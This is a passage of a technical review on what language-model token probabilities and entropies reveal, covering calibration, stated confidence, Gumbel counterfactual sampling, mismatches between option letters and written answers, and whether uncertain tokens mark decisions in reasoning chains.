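Their main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will output "heads" as often as writers do in that context, which could be almost any share of the time. A model that has to predict the next toss should always output "heads", because it will then be right 60% of the time. If it output "heads" in only 60% of its replies, it would be right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, of the time. A user who wants to know the coin's bias needs 0.6. The predictor's probability of 1.0 for "heads" is the right policy for predicting tosses, but it would be badly overconfident as an estimate of the bias.

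The prompt can also change which distribution a model should produce. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should match how often "are" follows those words in text. But if the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to one, provided it is the most common continuation. Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend reply that the difference is not a defect, and say the same about much of the overconfidence that other researchers have measured in instruction-tuned models. They argue that the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to match the probability that the answer is correct.

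The argument is convincing for models that have had all of this training, but Nakkiran and colleagues give reason to qualify it for models that have only been pretrained. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was correct. The two matched well for pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence, across several model families and four datasets. The match was unreliable after instruction tuning, or when the pretrained models wrote a chain of thought first.

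Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a model that puts 70% of its probability on its top answers to a set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would improve its predictions of text, and pretraining should find such a simple improvement. To make this adjustment, the network needs some estimate of which answer it will give before it writes the first token. A chain of thought makes that hard to estimate. They have fully proved only one of the three steps in this explanation, though their experiments fit all of it.

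The good match is for shares of meanings across many samples, not for a single logprob. It concerns questions with known answers, where the text a model learns from is probably right more often than it is about the colour of bananas. Most people also use models that have had the later training.

### Stated probabilities as a remedy

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction. If the prompt asks for the chance of heads, the most accurate reply is "60%", so training for accuracy no longer pushes the model towards giving heads a probability of 100%. This also helps when opinion is divided. If 10% of people think the Earth is flat and a model samples its answers in proportion to public opinion, it will confidently say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. A model that describes the split can give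 the same information in every conversation, along with the scientific evidence.

In the abstract on the conference's website, headed *Position*, they call stated probabilities the only theoretically sound method, but in the paper itself they also allow for a separate estimator trained to produce probabilities. They accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, and that listing every possible outcome with a probability is impractical for something as long as a story. They think better models could overcome both problems, whereas a logprob measures the wrong quantity however good the model is.

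A model's stated confidence, which was meant to replace token probabilities, is itself sampled from them because it also consists of tokens. Yu and colleagues demonstrate this with a Llama model trained to report its confidence. For a single answer, several different confidence values had substantial probability, and responses that gave the same answer reported different values.

Yu and colleagues train models by rewarding correct answers for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. They then measure confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agree. On four sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the Llama model fell from 0.17 to 0.11. Two methods that train the model's stated confidence left gaps of 0.16 and 0.20. With a Mistral model, Yu and colleagues' method had almost no advantage, leaving a gap of 0.130 compared with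 0.133 for the better of the other two.

Dixon also compared the two kinds of probability on 200 short market commentaries that had to be sorted into four classes. The probabilities of the phrases for each class picked the right class 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model printed. Wagner and Abend cite an earlier comparison in which stated probabilities were better calibrated. Their account of the problem seems better supported than their solution, but the rival methods do not justify reading confidence from a coloured token either. Dixon's method requires someone to define the classes and their phrases in advance, and Yu and colleagues' method requires special training and many samples.

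None of these methods explains why a model gave a particular answer. Given a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.9, a doctor could expect such answers to be right 90% of the time, but would not know whether the test results or the professor's remark had produced this one.

### What the same random draw would have given

A path also leaves out the random draw that selected each sampled token. It records that A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, but not how close the draw came to selecting B.

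To separate the effect of a changed prompt from the luck of the draw, Chatzi and colleagues use a method of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. The software draws a separate random number $U_v$ for every token, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the highest total:

$$T = \arg\max_v \left( \log P(v) + U_v \right)$$

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The software can then save those numbers and reuse them with different probabilities.

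If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, then adding the noise to the log probabilities gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, so the model writes A. If a changed prompt gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the noise stays the same, the totals are −0.49 and −0.19, and the model writes B. With this noise, the model writes A whenever A's probability is above about 0.57, so the original choice was close. The method also has counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown relative to the original's. A prompt change that raises A's probability relative to B's will therefore never turn an A into a B.

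Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story by Llama 3 8B about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything she cares about. They changed her name to Maeve after the first sentence and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it repeated the original until the captain sighted the island, and then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and got a happy ending. Since the noise was the same, the new ending must come from the name's effect on the probabilities. But another set of noise might have reversed the result, because one changed word alters every later distribution. Testing whether the name Maeve generally leads to happy endings would require repeating the comparison with many draws of the noise.

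They did something closer to that with 114 people from invented census records. When they switched a person's sex and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so an ordinary comparison of the two groups did not show the effect. A more recent paper, *Gumbel Machine* (2026), reuses noise in the same way to produce versions of a student's writing that would deserve a different mark.

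Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, change the model and keep the prompt. For text whose sampling noise nobody saved, their algorithm draws a set of noise at random from those that could have produced the text. They edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then examined how 75 sentences that put it in Paris would have read under the edited model. In one case, the edit changed the museum's founder (from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian) and founding date (from 1308 to 1108) as well as the city. On random Wikipedia sentences, where the edit should have made no difference, it changed 10–15% of the text.

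Rome appeared in 54.6% of the edited Louvre sentences and Paris in the rest. These figures don't measure how often the edited model would say "Paris" in a fresh conversation, because the algorithm had inferred the noise from sentences that contained "Paris", so the noise already favoured that word.

What a model would have said under different probabilities also depends on the sampler. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a sampler can divide a line from 0 to 1 in that order and pick a random point on it. The point 0.45 gives B. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same point gives A, even though B's probability has grown by a larger proportion than A's. A Gumbel sampler with its noise held fixed would never switch from B to A in this case. Both samplers produce any given token with the same frequency, so repeated runs cannot show which one a system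 uses, but they can give different answers about what would have happened. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version partly because, among methods that add independent noise from the same distribution to every score and take the highest, it is the only one that reproduces the softmax when there are more than two options. That makes it a reasonable convention, but if the software actually picks a point on a line, the Gumbel answer describes a different system.

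Fixed noise can also preserve a token while its meaning changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. To estimate what the model would have done if it had met a lion, the method reuses the noise inferred from the first choice. That noise favours the token "2" again, but option 2 is now to face the animal, so the method makes a model that was cautious with the bear more likely to confront the lion. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the kind of action, here a cautious one, and favour whichever options fit it in the new scene. A person or another language model must first decide that caution is the feature that matters.

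## Whether the probabilities match the answers models write

Researchers often score a language model on multiple-choice questions without letting it write an answer. They compare the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply and count the most likely letter as the model's choice. This method treats a single token's probability as a sign of what the model would say, which is easy to check by letting the model write its reply.

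### Option letters and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most likely answer letter with the written answer for six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. A trained classifier identified the option each written answer chose. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the letter and the written answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with a prompt that asked for only a single letter.

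| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of likeliest letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

These models are now old, and the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the reason for the mismatch still applies. The models wrote their replies by greedy decoding, so each reply began with the most probable token. If that token had been an option letter, the two methods would nearly always have agreed. Suppose instead that "Sure" has a probability of 0.97, "C" has 0.02 and "A" has 0.01. The first-token method records C, but the model writes "Sure" and may well go on to choose A. The 0.02 is a correct probability that the reply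 will begin with "C", which is different from the probability that the reply will end up choosing C.

Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the survey questions, though not all. Llama 2 7B refused to give an opinion on about half of those questions. It also refused every MMLU question in a category on moral scenarios. Ranking the answer letters by probability still produced answers and a score for that category.

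An example in the prompt could also change the model's most likely first letter more than it changed the written answer. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), added typos, swapped words and reordered the options to test whether first-token or written answers were steadier. It measured the entropy of the answers over repeated runs, with lower entropy meaning steadier answers. With reordered options, Llama 2 7B's first-token answers had an entropy of 1.04 bits and its written answers 0.68. For Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually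 started its answers with a letter, both were 0.52.

Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading its third token, where the letter should be, but this helped only slightly. The first tokens understated Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, which was 30.2% by that measure and 50.8% by its written answers.

### Forcing an unlikely opening

The mismatch came from reading tokens that the model was unlikely to write. A token with a probability close to one raises a different problem, because the model will almost certainly write it and a display will show it as a very confident choice. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested how much such a choice matters. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check.)

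For each problem, they took the model's 20 most probable first tokens, skipping spaces and formatting markers. The tokens were mostly words like "First", "Let" or "To". They appended one of these tokens to the prompt as the start of the model's reply and let the model continue as usual. They repeated this for each rank and counted how many replies reached the right answer. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

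| Instruction-tuned model | Probability of top opener | Probability of 20th opener | Correct with top opener | Correct with 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.66% | 96.63% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.653 | 0.00001 | 87.69% | 85.41% |

Gemma's top opener was about three million times as likely as its 20th, but its accuracy was about 96.6% with either, so replies starting with each must give the same answer at least 93% of the time. Switching openers lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy by six percentage points, the largest drop in the nine combinations of model and dataset tested. The size of the drop had little to do with how much more likely the top opener was.

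The base version of Gemma 4 31B, before instruction tuning, spread its probability over more openers. Its accuracy was lower with less probable openers, falling from 70.01% with the first to 55.30% with the 20th. The tuned version had a much stronger preference among openers, but the ones it preferred gave almost no gain in accuracy.

Kim and No suggest how training could produce such a preference. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and every token in a better-than-average solution gets the same credit, including the opener. The most common opener is there for most of the successes, whether or not it contributed to them. In Qwen2.5 7B, its probability rose as training went on. (The same opener is also there for most of the failures, which get negative credit, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

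A probability of 0.995 shows a strong preference in the sense that about 995 of every 1,000 replies will start with that token. It doesn't show how much the rest of the reply depends on the token, or how likely the model is to give the same answer each time. On a problem about how many glasses of water a man drinks in a week, almost all of eight ordinary replies from a trained Qwen2.5 3B began with "To" or "First". The eight replies gave five different answers, from 7 to 22, and the correct answer was 26.

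Kim and No also found that, despite similar accuracy, replies with different openers varied more in meaning than ordinary samples did, even with the first token removed. GSM8K problems have one right answer and many ways to reach it, so a model can easily recover from an odd start. If the first token is "Yes" or "No", forcing the other one would probably change the answer.

### How far training narrows the choices

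The sharp preference for one opener is part of a wider pattern. To measure it, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens that a model has at an average step:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\, H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy of the whole text of $N$ tokens, given the prompt $x$. In the small tree from earlier, the first step has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the second has an average entropy of 0.6 × 3.32 + 0.4 × 0.47 bits. The total is about 3.15 bits, or 1.58 bits per step. Since the entropy is in bits, the branching factor is $2^{1.58}$, or about 3. The tree is as unpredictable as one with three equally likely tokens at each step.

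Yang and colleagues estimated this entropy from 50 sampled replies to each prompt. For long replies, they used the average negative logprob of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the reply gets longer. They sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.9, so their figures describe the truncated distribution.

Instruction-tuned models usually had branching factors two to five times lower than their base versions. At the start of a reply, the difference could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. With a branching factor of 1.2, most tokens have few plausible alternatives, so a probability of 0.95 is routine. The same probability from a base model would be more informative about that particular token.

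The branching factor also tended to fall as a text went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more text of its own. High probabilities late in a reply are therefore partly an effect of the model having more of its own text to continue. Colours that show higher probabilities towards the end don't necessarily mean that the model has become more certain of its facts.

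Yang and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning mostly steers a model towards stock phrases such as "Sure", which would leave even the base model with few likely continuations. In one test, a base Llama 3 70B wrote the text, and a small instruction-tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped afterwards. The test shows that a few words can be enough to narrow a base model's choices, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning works the same way.

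It is also unclear which stage of tuning matters most. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, training on example responses cut the branching factor by 42.3%, and later training on preferences between responses cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the second stage had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for the first.

### Coins, dice and marbles

Some questions have a correct probability, so we can compare a model's distribution with that as well as with the model's own answer. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models sentences such as one about Tommy reaching blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and recorded the probabilities of "blue" and "red" as the next word. They added up the probabilities of variants such as "Red" and "red", so the spelling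 of the word made little difference. The correct probability of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

Twelve instruction-tuned models were tested on many such sentences, with prompts that told them to match their probabilities to the numbers. All of them did worse than a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option. On the marble problems, the correct distributions had an average entropy of 0.81 bits, and instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy by about 0.5 bits on average.

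Wagner and Abend would expect GPT-4o's near-certainty about red from a model trained to give the single best answer, since red is very slightly the better guess. But such training can't explain the effects of word order, which has no bearing on which marble Tommy will draw. When the prompt listed purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, although there were more white marbles in half of them. When white came first, it tended to pick whichever colour was more numerous.

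Toney-Wails and Wails left the numbers out of the prompt and asked for the outcomes of familiar random events, such as a coin flip, a die roll or a card drawn from a deck. GPT-4.1 answered "heads" in all ten coin flips, with a probability of almost exactly one. It answered "4" in all ten die rolls, with an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt said the die was fair. Asking for a Shakespeare play "uniformly at random" cut the average probability of the chosen play from 0.66 to 0.20, which is still higher than the roughly 0.03 that an even choice would give.

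All of these answers were possible outcomes, and GPT-4.1 described the odds correctly when the researchers asked about them in a separate chat. Someone relying on that description would expect the model to roll each number about equally often, but it rolls a 4 nearly every time, as the logprob implies. The logprob is therefore a very good estimate of how GPT-4.1 behaves when asked to roll a die, even though it is a terrible estimate of how a real die behaves.

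The other model, DeepSeek, also rolled a 4 all ten times, but its reported probabilities for a 4 averaged only 0.3 with the plain prompt and 0.59 with the fair die. Ten 4s in a row would be extremely unlikely at those probabilities, so the model may not have sampled from them.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

GPT-4.1 gave its die rolls without any reasoning. For reasoning models, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats the answer's probability as conditional on both the question and the reasoning so far. To get the overall probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, one has to add up all the chains of thought $c$ that the model might have written:

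$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, c)$$

Suppose a model reasons its way to A in 60% of its replies and to B in the other 40%, and the final answer token has a probability of 0.99 in every reply. The 0.99 doesn't measure how often the model gives either answer across replies. The lamp price in the ELI5 tutorial followed the same pattern.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared answer-token probabilities in models that reason and models that don't. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, first answered multiple-choice questions with a single character and no reasoning. Kumaran rescaled the options' probabilities with a temperature chosen on separate questions, then took the probability of the option the model chose. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 62%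 to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Guessing would give 50%. The confidence the models stated when asked did worse, at 51% to 68%.

The models then decided whether to give their answer to a user or withhold it. Token probabilities predicted this decision about as well as they predicted correctness. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, which suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a model's tendency to give an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

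Kumaran found that the probabilities of reasoning models' final answer tokens were nearly all close to one. On most of the multiple-choice questions, Kumaran therefore cut off the reasoning 95% of the way through, asked the model for its current answer, and read the options' probabilities. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons that the available logprobs allowed.

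Probabilities read earlier in the reasoning can be a worse guide to the right answer. On SuperGPQA, a set of hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash often hadn't settled on an option after 95% of its reasoning. The probabilities at that point were less saturated, but they picked out the right answer only 52% of the time in the same kind of pairwise comparison. After all of the reasoning, that figure rose to 58%, but far more of the probabilities were saturated.

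Kumaran's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of thought rather than concentrated at the answer. The experiments show that the answer token is a poor place to look for that uncertainty, but they don't test whether it is spread over the chain of thought. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) offers some support. On mathematical and logical problems, how uncertainty changed during the reasoning strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct.

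Generating the reasoning again doesn't always reveal a mistake either. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes models that commit to a wrong approach early and then reach the same wrong answer in every sample. Even the overall probability of that answer would then be close to one.

### When one position is informative

The probabilities at a single position are most informative when the token there is the answer itself, the model has done no reasoning beforehand, and the possible answers have nearly all of the probability. Kumaran's single-character answers met the first two conditions by design. The third is easy to check by adding up the options' probabilities. On the marble problems, eight of Lovering and colleagues' 12 instruction-tuned models gave the two colours at least 99% of the probability between them, while the base models gave them only 30% to 54%. When the total is that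 low, the model will often write something else, so the ratio between the two colours is of little use for predicting what it will write.

Even when all three conditions hold, the probability is mainly a prediction of the model's next token. Using it to judge whether the answer is correct requires a further test on questions with known answers, and Kumaran's 62% to 80% shows that probability and correctness can be related, but only loosely. It also helps to reorder the options and read the probabilities again. If GPT-4o mini gives purple a high probability only when purple comes first, the probability depends on the order of the options as well as on the marbles.

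A high probability is a much weaker guide when it belongs to the first word of a longer reply or to an answer that follows a chain of thought. The first word may be probable only because the model often phrases replies that way, and the answer may be probable only because the model has already written that conclusion. These probabilities look the same as one that does separate one answer from another, so the reader has to know what kind of token a probability belongs to before giving it any weight.

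## Whether uncertain tokens mark the decisions in a chain of reasoning

The final answer of a reasoning model usually has a probability close to one, so finding the choice that produced it means looking earlier, in the reasoning. Most tokens there are also nearly certain, but a minority have several plausible alternatives, and these may be the decisions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made an influential case for this view, and several later papers on training reasoning models build on it or dispute it.

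### The case for forks

They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and computed the token entropy at more than a million positions. Just over half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, which leaves practically no choice. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, and the researchers called the tokens there forking tokens. (These figures use natural logarithms. On that scale, the first step of the small tree, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, has an entropy of 0.673 and would just qualify.)

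The words fit the idea that uncertain tokens mark decisions. Among common tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", which often start a new step or change direction. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions, which complete something already started.

But Wang, Yu and colleagues identified these tokens by entropy alone, without replacing any to see whether the answer changed. They needed more evidence that the tokens steer the reasoning, and offered two experiments.

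In one experiment, researchers set the temperature separately for the high-entropy positions and for the rest. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt the AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense. Some of this contrast would appear whatever the uncertain tokens did, because a token with a probability of 0.999 can hardly become more certain, and most alternatives to the second half of a word are errors. The drop in scores when the uncertain tokens became more predictable is more informative, because it should have been small if those tokens had all been interchangeable wordings.

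The other experiment used DAPO, a variant of the GRPO training method. Normally every token in a solution contributes to the model's update, but in this experiment only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on all tokens and on only that 20%.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
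| Qwen3-32B base | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |

Training the 8B model on only the more certain four fifths of the tokens made it much worse. The researchers suggest that training mainly on uncertain tokens keeps a model exploring different solutions, since average entropy stayed highest when they trained on about a fifth of the tokens.

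An 11-point gain on AIME amounts to only about three problems, because each year has 30. The 32B model also wrote longer solutions after the restricted training, averaging 12,198 tokens on AIME 2024 instead of 9,644, which may explain part of its improvement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the restricted training also led to higher scores, but both versions scored so low that the researchers find the result less convincing.

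Both experiments treat the uncertain fifth of tokens as a single group. They are good evidence that the group contains tokens that matter, but the results would be much the same if a small part of the group produced the whole effect.

### High entropy without consequence

Suppose a model has already computed that a total is 12. It might write "12" next, with probability 0.5, or first write "So", "Thus", "Then" or "Hence", with probability 0.125 each, and then "12". The entropy is 1.39, about twice the threshold, but the answer is 12 in every case. At another position, the model will write either "12" or "7", with probability 0.5 each, and keep that number as its answer. The entropy there is only 0.69, so ranking by entropy puts this position below the first, even though only this choice affects the answer.

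Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy to show where it comes from. They list connectives and formatting tokens, which they call scaffolding, and treat every other token as content. If $s$ is the total probability of the scaffolding tokens, then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_S + (1-s)\,H_C$$

Here $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether the next token is scaffolding, $H_S$ is the uncertainty about which scaffolding token it is if so, and $H_C$ is the uncertainty about which content token it is if not. In the first example, the three terms are 0.69, 0.5 × 1.39 and 0. In the second they are 0, 0 and 0.69, so only the second position has any uncertainty about content.

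Scaffolding, defined as a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, accounted for 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in models trained heavily on mathematics or on the outputs of a reasoning model. The share was 19% to 24% in general Qwen2.5 models and at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia, which were given solutions written by others. The problem seems to be worst in the kind of model whose reasoning people most want to explain.

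Discarding every connective would be a mistake, however, because "wait" and "thus" can lead to quite different next steps. In one model trained on a reasoning model's outputs, Papamichalis and Ruane found that knowing the connective reduced the uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats, more than the uncertainty of a coin flip. This shows that the connective affects what comes next, but it doesn't show whether the connective affects the final answer.

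A second way to test the claim is to identify planning tokens without using entropy, then measure how far they overlap with high-entropy tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. These included phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They counted every token in these phrases as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

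Those two results conflict less than they seem to. If 4% of all tokens are planning tokens and 60% of them fall in the top 30% by entropy, they make up 8% of that group. That is twice their share of the text, but the other 92% of the high-entropy tokens would still not be planning tokens. The true share of planning tokens could be higher than the study found, because the phrase list is incomplete and misses a bare "wait". The researchers chose the phrases because they are common and sound strategic, and did not test whether changing one changes the answer.

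Replacing tokens directly tests whether they affect the answer. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, such as the number of treasury shares at the end of June 2024. For each reply, their method takes the five positions with the highest entropy and tries the three most likely alternative tokens at each one. The model then continues ten times from each replacement. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer.

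In one example of a false alarm, the uncertain token could be "company" or "company's", and the choice did not matter. In an example of real forks, one uncertain token dated a number to "2024" or "2023", and another described the numbers as "different" or "consistent". These examples show that selecting tokens by entropy alone can pick out a choice of wording instead of a decision, but they don't show how often this happens.

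Some of the forks that passed the test were connectives. In a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning without written examples of reasoning, words such as "but", "if" and "because" dominated the list. The version that first learned from human explanations had more words tied to the task, such as "different" and "annual". So neither the kind of word nor its entropy is enough to tell whether a token is a fork.

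The test can also produce false positives, because it doesn't compare its results with continuations from the original token. If a model is almost evenly split between yes and no, more than half of its continuations could contradict the original answer regardless of which token is at that position.

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, looked at tokens that had a low probability themselves, which is slightly different from having a high-entropy distribution. Across nine models, the frequent ones included openers such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which they describe as largely interchangeable. Kim and No's experiments are consistent with this, since forcing the opening mostly changed accuracy only a little. Other frequent low-probability tokens were words of doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", where the model may have run into real trouble, and a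 display that colours tokens by probability would not distinguish these from the openers.

### Low entropy at a token that matters

A token can also decide the answer and still have low entropy. Suppose a problem asks for the chance of drawing two red marbles from a bag of three red and two blue ones, but doesn't specify whether the first marble is put back. When the model states its assumption about replacement, it writes "without" with probability 0.9 and "with" with probability 0.1. The answer is 3/10 without replacement and 9/25 with it, so one reply in ten will have a different answer because of this token. Its entropy is 0.33, less than half the threshold.

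The threshold is very strict for choices between two options. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.693, when they are equally likely, so it only passes 0.672 if the less likely token has a probability of about 0.4 or more. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.61 and falls in the group that Wang, Yu and colleagues left out. Five synonyms at 0.2 each have an entropy of 1.61. Entropy rises with the number of alternatives, and there are often more ways to phrase a thought than there are answers to a question.

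Confident mistakes are even harder to find. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) broadly agrees that uncertain tokens often coincide with forks, but notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident hallucinations. If a model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.99 and bases its argument on it, the entropy at that token is almost zero, even though a different date would have changed the answer.

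To measure how many important tokens entropy finds, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, needed a separate definition of importance. They took a correct solution, replaced one token with the second most likely one, and let the model finish by greedy decoding. If the new answer was wrong, they labelled the token causal. They did this for 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and compared three ways of ranking the tokens:

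- by entropy
- by how much the probabilities of the final answer change when a blank replaces the token (OAR-P)
- by a faster estimate of that change, which uses the model's gradients and needs only one backward pass (OAR-G)

For each ranking, they calculated the share of causal tokens in the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The entropy ranking included substantially fewer causal tokens than either of the other rankings at every cutoff, and the OAR-P ranking included the most.

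The comparison is somewhat unfair to entropy, because the second most likely token can be very unlikely. After "3 × 4 =", a model might give "12" a probability of 0.9999. Forcing it to write "13" could well ruin the solution, so "12" would count as causal, even though the model would write something else only once in 10,000 attempts. The answer depends on that token, but there was no real choice to make, unlike in the marble problem. A single greedy continuation is also weak evidence for a label, since a solution can go wrong after a small change of wording for reasons that have little to do with the word. OAR-P also has an advantage because it measures much the same thing as the label, namely what happens to the answer when a token changes.

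*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio et al., 2026) tested whether entropy can identify which parts of a chain of thought to delete. Earlier papers disagreed about whether to delete the low-entropy or high-entropy parts, and most didn't compare either with random deletion. The study deleted parts of finished chains of thought and made models answer immediately from what was left. Across six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, keeping high-entropy or low-entropy sentences was not significantly better than keeping random ones. When gpt-oss-20b kept half of its reasoning or less on AIME 2025 problems, random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of its original accuracy, compared with 60% to 89% for high-entropy sentences and 40% to 79% for low-entropy ones. The numbers in a chain of thought seem to be a large part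 of what entropy misses.

When the researchers kept single tokens instead of sentences, choosing low-entropy ones did beat random selection, but only in mathematics. They traced this to digits. Where a number belongs, there are few options, so number tokens tend to have low entropy while carrying much of the content. To separate the effect of the tokens from that of the broken text around them, the researchers also copied in the internal states that the kept tokens had in the full reasoning. Keeping only the numbers, 10% to 20% of the tokens, then nearly restored full accuracy on AIME 2025. On another set of mathematics problems, low-entropy tokens without the numbers did worse than random ones. On graduate-level science questions, no selection method had an advantage.

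This experiment tests what a model needs to read to reach the answer, not where it could have gone another way. A number can be essential without being a decision, like the "12" after "3 × 4 =". But someone who used entropy to find the important parts of a calculation would skip much of it. Deletion tests can also make a method of scoring tokens look better than it is if the reasoning states the answer before the end. Papamichalis and Ruane found that copying these answers accounted for a quarter to a half of the accuracy in tests of this kind. Once they removed the answers, no scoring method did better than keeping a random unbroken stretch of text.

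Some researchers now use entropy only to choose candidates. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) states that uncertainty alone does not imply causal importance, so its method filters out tokens with extremely low entropy and then scores the rest by what changes without them. The scoring can rule out interchangeable synonyms, but the method misses any confident mistake that the filter removed. Pang and colleagues' method has the same gap because it tests only the five most uncertain positions. Starting with entropy saves computation, since testing five positions with that method takes 150 continuations per reply and testing every position in a chain of 10,000 tokens would take 300,000.

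### Why entropy can still help in training

Defenders of entropy can reply that they needed it only to choose which tokens to train on, not to explain single outputs. A rough guide can be good enough for choosing training tokens.

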